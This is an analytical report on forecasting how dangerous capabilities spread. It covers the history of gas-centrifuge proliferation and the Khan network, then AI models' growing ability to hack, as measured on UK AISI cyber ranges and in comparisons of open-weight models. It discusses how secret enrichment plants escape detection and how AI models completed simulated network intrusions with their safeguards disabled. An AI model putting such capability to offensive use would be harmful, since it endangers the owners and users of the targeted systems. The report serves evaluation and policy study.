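The United States rejected the centrifuge in 1942. It later decided that centrifuges could not compete with its existing gaseous-diffusion plants, while Europeans remained interested in them, according to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009). American spies then learned that Soviet engineers had made important advances.

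The centrifuge, unlike Iraq's calutrons, worried officials well before it spread. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) collects American documents from around 1960. In one, the commission warned that building a secret centrifuge plant would "not be too difficult", though its experts thought some countries would need outside help and would struggle to hide a plant completely. They were most worried about West Germany, which had the most extensive programme that they knew of and was running it without secrecy. An "unfriendly" country such as China might buy the technology.

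The United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge work, under an understanding that the National Security Archive dates to 1960. The three European countries later developed centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. In the early 1970s its plant at Almelo in the Netherlands was supposed to be secure, but The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop inside the centrifuge building and workers passing through without full clearance. Classification did not stop the most important theft, in which Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who visited regularly, took centrifuge plans home.

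### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to find

Older enrichment plants were enormous and used a great deal of electricity, which made them easier for intelligence agencies to find. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it would be hard to identify from above.

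Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, puts the cost of developing enrichment "on a meaningful scale" at a few hundred million dollars or more. Both figures may be fair, since Kemp's is for a very small plant and Acton's includes developing the technology. But the difference matters to a forecaster, because many more governments could hide $20 million in a budget than several hundred million.

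### Kemp's evidence from twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

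Ordinary manufacturing improved until it could produce the machines, even though they had not become simpler. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s. Tools that had been state of the art when the United States designed its export controls had become common, and he concludes that today's policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he calls it "misguided" to believe that most countries would have to import the equipment to build a bomb.

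More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently. Many, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Kemp thinks they were satisfied with the option and valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that if a lack of equipment isn't what stops states from building a bomb, governments have to address the threats and the desire for status that make states want one.

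Kemp's evidence is stronger for some states than for others. Italy and Sweden had excellent engineers, so their success is weak evidence of what a country with hardly any industry could do. Because he studied programmes that had already started, he would have missed any government that export controls discouraged from starting one. He makes an exception for Libya, and possibly Iraq, whose institutions were too weak to run a research programme well, and he accepts that export controls can further hinder such states.

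### Laser enrichment, the expected successor

While centrifuges were spreading, many specialists worried about lasers, which can separate uranium isotopes because each isotope absorbs slightly different colours of light. A laser plant might be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less power, which would make it even harder to find.

The technology was very hard to make profitable. Acton recounts that the American programme ended in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. The company that ended it had a partnership with Silex, an Australian firm with its own laser process, but left the partnership in 2003 and turned to centrifuges. General Electric bought the rights in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi received a US licence for a commercial plant in September 2012. More than three years later, the venture had not decided whether to build it.

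Nobody in government seems to have assessed whether the plant would help laser enrichment spread. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered this outside its job, apart from checking how the company protected secrets. The joint venture wrote its own assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

The commercial trouble is only weak evidence that lasers are a poor route to a bomb, because a government that wants a few bombs can accept a method too expensive for a company, as Iraq did with calutrons. Still, forecasters listed lasers as a possible route for decades, while states that wanted enriched uranium kept choosing centrifuges. By about 2016, fourteen states were operating enrichment plants of some kind. Acton writes that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea used centrifuges based on technology taken from Urenco, and that Brazil and India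 may have too.

### The Khan network in four stages

The plans Khan stole became the basis of Pakistan's centrifuges. He then built a network of suppliers that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that this slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual account that it greatly accelerated their spread.

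Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each of which can go wrong.

| Stage | What it means | What happened with Khan's centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, for a design that Urenco had abandoned |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Buyers lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, trained staff and suitable industry |
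| Integration | They change their existing systems to fit it | Pakistan had to redo its enrichment plans; Libya had little clear reason to persist |
| Stabilization | Others act to contain or reverse the spread | Intelligence agencies traced the parts and infiltrated the network |

The middle two stages largely overlap with adoption-capacity theory, which is also about whether an organization can use what it has bought. The last stage adds other governments' responses, which most models of spread leave out.

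Pakistan had been working on a simpler centrifuge before it switched to Khan's plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years, while simpler programmes that countries ran themselves took two on average. Khan did not know why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials and dimensions, so his team had to work out much of this again. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans also lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

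Comparing Pakistan's six years with other countries' two probably overstates the delay. The countries that built simple centrifuges in two years may have had better engineers, in which case Pakistan might have taken longer than two years with any design. But Pakistan did abandon a simpler plan for a harder one, and changing everything built around the first plan must have taken time.

Selling the same machine to several customers also made those customers easier to find. Once intelligence agencies knew which parts to look for, an order for those parts pointed to another buyer. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had the ship stopped on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. Knowledge of the machines also helped the people who sabotaged Iran's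 centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

North Korea fits the argument less well. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. An order for aluminium tubes had revealed the programme earlier, but governments made poor use of the warning. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's network did not bring that test forward. He accepts that centrifuges have since helped the country build a larger arsenal, an effect that a forecast covering only the date of its first bomb would miss.

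Iran's case also makes it hard to call the network's effect a success for nonproliferation. Iran started from Khan's poor design, which delayed its programme by years but did not end it. It eventually enriched uranium to 60%, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

### Motives or countermeasures?

Kemp concludes that efforts to control the spread of nuclear weapons have to shift their focus from technology to motives. Montgomery concludes that new technologies will probably change little on balance, because difficulties and countermeasures tend to offset the help they give. But Montgomery agrees that motives matter, and thinks that Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and others stopped early because they had no clear reason to continue.

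Kemp and Montgomery differ over what the next determined state will do. Kemp's conclusion holds only if that state builds simple centrifuges from ordinary parts without anyone noticing. The country histories are good evidence that states can build such machines, but whether they can do it unnoticed is hard to test, because a plant that nobody has found is not in anyone's data. Montgomery's conclusion depends on states continuing to take shortcuts that slow them down and leave evidence. His case study is well chosen, because the Khan network is where one would most expect shared technology to speed things up. But it is only one network, and the next government can learn from its history. If that government builds a simple machine itself, the two-year average applies and there may be no suspicious orders to trace.

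A calculation with invented figures shows how much the spread of nuclear weapons depends on detection. Suppose ten states could build a bomb, and each has a 1% chance per year of deciding to. The table gives the expected number of new nuclear states after twenty years.

| | Nobody finds the programmes | 20% chance each year of finding and stopping a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes take two years | 1.7 | 1.1 |
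| Programmes take six years | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Programmes take two years, but states are half as likely to decide | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kemp's point is that if secret programmes stay secret, halving the chance that a state starts one achieves more than making each one take three times as long. If other governments can find and stop these programmes, slowing them down becomes more useful, because governments have six years instead of two to catch each one.

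Evidence on detecting secret centrifuge plants is mixed. The plants give off heat, which Montgomery thinks is probably how analysts found one at Kangson in North Korea. Commercial satellites have also made it easier for people outside government to search. But governments that build plants later can learn from these discoveries what to hide.

Montgomery applies the same reasoning to newer tools. 3D printing could let a state make centrifuge parts without ordering them, but it would need special metal powders, and buying those could reveal what it was doing. AI could help engineers develop the parts faster, but it could also help analysts pick out suspicious sites. Judging from past cases, Montgomery expects such effects to roughly cancel out. That judgement depends heavily on tacit knowledge remaining scarce, so a tool that could replace an experienced engineer would weaken it.

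### Pelopidas's objection

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, thinks experts have misread this whole history, partly because of the word "proliferation". It comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor encourages people to think of weapons as spreading by themselves, the way cells multiply, with each new nuclear state setting off the next, and to overlook that governments choose whether to acquire them.

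His counts are a useful corrective. On the most pessimistic figures, 39 states had ever engaged in nuclear weapons activity, about a fifth of the world's countries. Of these, 28 gave up and ten succeeded. Nor did the total always rise. He counts ten states with nuclear weapons on their territory in 1991 and six in 1996, after South Africa had dismantled its bombs and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had returned the Soviet weapons they inherited. (The three former Soviet republics are a generous inclusion, because Moscow kept control over the launch of those weapons.)

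Egypt is his main example against the theory that one country's bomb leads its neighbours to build their own. Egypt began a weapons programme in the 1950s, when few people knew about Israel's. By the time it gave up, around 1970, Israel's programme was much better known and Egypt had lost a war to Israel. The theory would have predicted the opposite.

Pelopidas also finds that weapons projects have failed more often as nuclear technology has spread, and that recent successes have taken longer than earlier ones. These findings count against any forecast based only on falling technical barriers. Kemp could argue that the states still trying have the weakest institutions, and Montgomery could argue that other governments have become better at obstructing them. The trend alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

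The comparison "28 against 10" makes serious programmes look easier to abandon than they are, because the 28 states that gave up range from Sweden, which did a great deal of work on a bomb, to countries that barely explored the idea. The figures also do not show why each state stopped. Some may have lost interest, while others gave way to pressure from governments acting on the fears Pelopidas criticizes.

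He is more persuasive when he argues that experts study unexpected bombs closely but forget unexpected decisions not to build one. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. When the invaders of Iraq found no nuclear weapons in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or buried them. A forecaster who uses past surprises to decide how wide a range to give should therefore include the welcome ones. Otherwise the range will extend far above the expected number of nuclear states but barely below it.

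## How AI capabilities and their spread have departed from forecasts

Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than most forecasters expected, whereas AI capabilities have more often arrived earlier than expected. Models learned to hack sooner than past trends suggested, partly because of a new training method that the main legal thresholds measured badly. The time freely downloadable models took to catch up with the leading models has been closer to what earlier measurements implied.

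### A new route in late 2024

For years the most convenient guide to an AI model's ability was its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers had found that models improved fairly predictably as this number grew. The measure also suited lawmakers, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶.

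In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Its scores rose with more of this training, and also when the finished model used more computation on each answer.

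Using more computing power at answer time can make a model more capable without retraining by letting it try more times, if a program can check the answers. As in the earlier example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. This approach suits hacking well because a program can check whether an attempt to break in worked.

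Chess programs had always played better with more time to search, so forecasters could have listed extra computing time during use as a route to greater capability earlier. But a forecast based only on training compute could not account for these gains.

### What this did to compute thresholds

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics. By DeepSeek's published figures, its base model uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token:

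> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training R1 took about a third of the compute set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set in the American ones. The reasoning training added only a small fraction to the total. A regulator could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ operations to cover R1, but that would also cover many older and weaker models.

Training thresholds also leave out the computing that users devote to getting answers. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their progress at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, recent models succeed so often that the measurement no longer works. On its simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens and thinks models would do even better with more. Whether a model is dangerous therefore depends partly on how much computing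 its user can use, which the developer cannot report in advance.

The largest models still exceed the compute thresholds. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting blog's 2026 analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the model took about 10²⁷ operations to train, which would be ten times the American thresholds. The thresholds are more likely to miss models from developers who follow the leaders, because those developers can reach a given ability with much less training compute.

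### Special training or general skill?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. To predict how the model's hacking skill would spread, forecasters needed to know where it came from. Other developers could build models that were equally capable overall but much worse at hacking if the skill came from special training, but if it came from general coding ability, every leading developer would probably reach it soon, whether or not they wanted to.

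The evidence mostly suggests that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general skill rather than special training. Its scores rose sharply on the general index described earlier as well as on hacking tests. The blog quotes the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, in which Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and withholds the details as sensitive. That passage is about progress in general, so it does not rule out some special training in hacking.

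AI models' hacking and software skills have improved at similar rates. AISI tracks the longest hacking tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

Before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Since the company had to reduce this ability, it was probably at least partly a by-product of improving the model's coding. Forecasters should therefore expect hacking ability to improve whenever coding does, unless the developer works to prevent it.

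### Seven months ahead of the trend

To use a flaw in software, an attacker has to find it and then build an exploit, a working method of attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two skills separately. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Extending the trend would have put a model this good in early November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead.

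How much the model improved at finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million of credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Some of the flaws might have been found earlier if anyone had spent as much on older models.

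The maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools, so they could compare Mythos Preview with them. It found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools at finding problems. This is weak evidence because it comes from one unusually clean program, but it fits Epoch AI's conclusion that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought the practical gain probably lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

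AISI had already revised its trend before Mythos Preview appeared. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, and three months later it revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate implies tasks about 2.8 times as long, and the second about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not measure by how much because it had too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them twelve hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

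*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a jump in AI capability that its author "completely failed to anticipate", though he had written about the future pace of AI shortly before. He tried to extend the new trend, but two months of data allowed very different projections. Anthropic's figures put the speed-up in general ability at 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with its model Opus 4.5, or 4.3-fold if it began with the next one, Opus 4.6. The length of task that AI can complete would grow fivefold in seven months if it doubled every three months, but 128-fold if it doubled every month. He thought the jump was probably an outlier, and noted that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

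### AISI's networks, from April to December

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than a single task. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment.

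Then AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones twice as often and also finished Cooling Tower. A forecaster who tracks only new model names would have missed this improvement.

Both ranges were easy in important respects. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore built harder ranges, and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

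AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI announced the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
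| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

(The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish. For GPT-5.5, the table uses AISI's later figure, which is one higher than the count that Anterola and colleagues used.)

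GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. These running costs would deter hardly any criminal groups.

The jump from no successes to all successes looks larger than the underlying improvement. A model that passes each step of a 30-step attack 90% of the time completes only 4% of its attempts, while one that passes each step 99% of the time completes 74%. Tests with separate tasks show a smaller change between the same two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any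 challenge at the top level. These are large gains, but a forecaster who saw only the Zero Energy results would think GPT-5.6 Sol had been harmless.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trailed the leading models at hacking. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on single tasks, and about as well as one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones. In 2025 AISI had privately measured lags of 6 to 10 months. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

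Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, looked less impressive when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it that month, before its weights were public. It scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test of building exploits from known flaws, the skill at which Mythos Preview had jumped ahead.

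In October, Epoch AI applied its hacking index to GLM-5.3, the newest leading open-weight model. The model scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's leading model of June, on three new ranges. On one of them, a small company network with standard protections, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that each successful Kimi run cost about $42. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison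 but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, which produced no refusals.

| Published | Open-weight model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Single hacking tasks | 4 months behind |
| July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months behind |
| July 2026 (Shen) | Kimi K3 | Joint British and American assessment | 32.2%, against 76.2% for US leaders |
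| October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months behind |
| December 2026 (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Similar to a model released 4.5 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the gap between closed models and models that anyone can download had "broadly held". The downloadable models had still become much more capable, because the closed models they trailed had made a big jump in the spring.

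Kimi K3.1 Pro also came from the reasoning route. Maier describes it as using the same base as Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 was far behind in July, but its successor matched the June leader by late October. The two results come from different tests, so comparing them does not show how much the extra training added. Still, anyone who assumed that the next advance in open models required a larger base model would have predicted that advance too late.

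### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about which skill matters. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long attack than on single tasks, though AISI trusts its results from cyber ranges less because it has few of them. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general scores, about six weeks less than its lag behind Mythos 5 in hacking.

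The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap added software then closed the gap. A lag measured with basic software may therefore disappear once the software improves, even without a new model.

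Ten attempts are also too few to rank models that perform similarly. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate of about 3% to 56%. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 comparable based on three ranges, but either model could still be clearly better.

Estimates also depend on which dates and versions are compared. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 24 October, 137 days after Mythos 5, and published the weights in November. The November date matters more to anyone worried about copies that nobody can recall. Early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview also caused confusion, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

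Open-weight models have still not caught up at some capability levels. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, completed Zero Energy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did not. By AISI's December report, open-weight models were therefore already three months behind at that level.

### Scoring forecasts of who would match Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, citing AISI, reported that open models "could soon" have them. Both predictions were loosely right, but neither gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score them. GPT-5.5, a closed rival, came out the same month as Mythos Preview and finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

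Measured lags can be turned into dated forecasts for open-weight models. Adding AISI's July range of 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a window from 7 August to 7 November 2026. AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. The older lag of 6 to 10 months gives a window from 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027.

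| Model that counts as the match | Approximate date | July lag (4 to 7 months) | 2025 lag (6 to 10 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | By early September 2026 | Right | Too late |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October 2026 | Right | Right |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a safer choice than GLM-5.3 as a model that matched Mythos Preview, because it matched Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than Mythos Preview. The case for GLM-5.3 comes from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, and Barry's index only partially supports it. Counting back six to seven months from the index result in mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 came out well before mid-October, and counting back from its release gives February or early March, before Mythos Preview existed.

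The July lag is right on either reading, but one event is weak evidence that it will be right next time. Its success also depended on open developers making a jump almost as large as Anthropic's in about the usual time. The leaders had not pulled away for good in April, and Kimi K3's poor result in July did not mean the gap was widening.

### Lambert's reassessment

Matching Mythos Preview on tests is different from causing the damage people feared. In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign of harm. He accused the people warning about open models of making a prediction that was likely to fail.

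Later that month, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert revisited his claim and looked up what others had said in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" on 9 April. Lambert still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive emergency repairs.

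Lambert's review is useful because he checked dated statements and admitted that he had never defined his main term. But he picked the quotations to illustrate his own argument, presenting Wiblin's as an exaggeration and Mowshowitz's as a more reasonable warning, so they are not a fair sample of what people expected. Predictions of "disaster" and "chaos" are also as hard to score as predictions that things will be "fine".

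His original argument is also weakened by the fact that Anthropic's partners had about five months to repair their software between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Those repairs may be one reason September was quiet, so the quiet is little evidence of what would have happened if criminals had had the same ability in April, before the repairs.

A month was also too short to give much evidence about who was right. Suppose the pessimists expected a 20% chance of an obvious disaster each month, and the optimists expected none. One month without a disaster would favour the optimists by only 1.25 to 1, and six such months would raise that to 3.8 to 1.

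### Do the tests overstate the harm?

Results on cyber ranges probably exaggerate what would happen in practice. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users, and the goal was narrow. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards, which an OpenAI customer would have to get round.

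An attacker still has work to do after a model builds a working exploit. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Lambert points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, and that a criminal would still have to get victims to a harmful website. Similarly, most of the flaws disclosed in October are evidence only that somebody, often a defender, found them. Reports that emergency responders were overstretched could mean that attacks were rising or, as Lambert thinks, that the system was working.

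The tests understate the danger in other ways. AISI notes that better software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. Criminals can also choose targets that are less secure than Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts against a network with the standard protections that AISI recommends to ordinary companies, and many companies lack those protections.

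## Watching for signs and planning while the route is unknown

Forecasters need to update a route forecast whenever something happens that is much more likely under one route than another. They can keep it current if they decide in advance what signs to look for, how likely each sign is under each route, and who could observe it. But defenders usually have to act before it is clear which route will come first, so they also need measures that work whichever one does.

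### Choosing the signs

An indicator is an observable sign that somebody is pursuing a particular route or is close to making it work. Suppose analysts are sure that a government is secretly trying to make bomb material. They think there is a 60% chance that it is making plutonium, a 30% chance that it is using centrifuges and a 10% chance of something else. The table lists four signs, with invented chances that each will appear within a year.

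| Sign | If plutonium | If centrifuges | If anything else | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel missing from a declared reactor | 50% | 1% | 1% | International inspectors |
| Orders for high-strength metal tubes | 20% | 80% | 50% | Suppliers and customs officers |
| A large, unexplained electricity supply | 10% | 10% | 60% | Satellite analysts |
| Specialists stop publishing | 30% | 40% | 40% | Other scientists |

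Missing fuel would be almost conclusive, but only inspectors can check for it. Specialists who stop publishing may have joined a secret programme, but their silence hardly helps to identify the route because it is about equally likely under all three. The "anything else" column is the hardest to fill in because nobody knows what an unlisted route would require.

The people who could see a sign often have no contact with the forecasters. A customs officer, for example, has no reason to report a shipment of tubes, so somebody has to tell the officer what to look for and whom to call.

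### Updating the forecast

Suppose the analysts now learn that the government has ordered tubes. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, to work out how far to change the forecast. For each route, they multiply the old probability by the chance that the government would order tubes if it were taking that route. They then divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

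| Route | Old probability | Chance of the sign | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 29% |
| Centrifuges | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Anything else | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.41 | 100% |

Centrifuges are now the most likely route, but plutonium still has a 29% chance because tubes have uses besides centrifuges. Iraq's aluminium tubes, for instance, turned out to be for rockets.

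Two reports of the same order should count as one piece of evidence. Analysts who mistook them for two separate orders would raise the probability of centrifuges to 80% without any new evidence.

### When nothing shows up

The absence of a sign can also change the forecast, but it is strong evidence against a route only if that route would probably have produced a sign the analysts could see. If they could see every order and saw none within a year, the probability of plutonium would rise to 81% and that of centrifuges would fall to 10%. If they would notice only one order in ten, seeing none would raise plutonium to just 61% and lower centrifuges to 29%.

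People often draw the wrong conclusion when the alarm was built for a different route. Suppose inspectors account for all the spent fuel. Plutonium falls from 60% to 43%, centrifuges rise from 30% to 43%, and anything else rises from 10% to 14%. The clean report is therefore a reason to look harder for other routes, as it would have been in Iraq before 1991. (This assumes that the government certainly has a programme. If it might not have one, a clean report also makes that more likely.)

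Biological sensors have the same weakness. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) points out that systems for detecting a biological attack looked for a short list of known pathogens, although biotechnology was making it possible to alter pathogens or create new ones. If a sensor detected nothing, that was evidence that nobody had released a pathogen on the list, but hardly any evidence about other pathogens.

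### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of new technologies and other changes. UK NSC's *Horizon scanning*, guidance for Britain's medical screening programmes, cites a review that found horizon scanning most useful for technologies 2 to 15 years away. That range suits vaccines and reactors better than AI, because freely downloadable AI models have matched leading ones within months.

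People scanning for threats first have to decide what to watch. In 2023 the US National Defense University held a workshop on this problem, and its Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction published the report, *How Emerging Technologies Become Emerging Threats*. In its announcement, the center warned that people often confuse emerging technologies with emerging threats, and that the United States struggles to identify which possible vulnerabilities matter most. A list of everything new would be very long and would still omit old methods that have become dangerous because someone else has acquired them.

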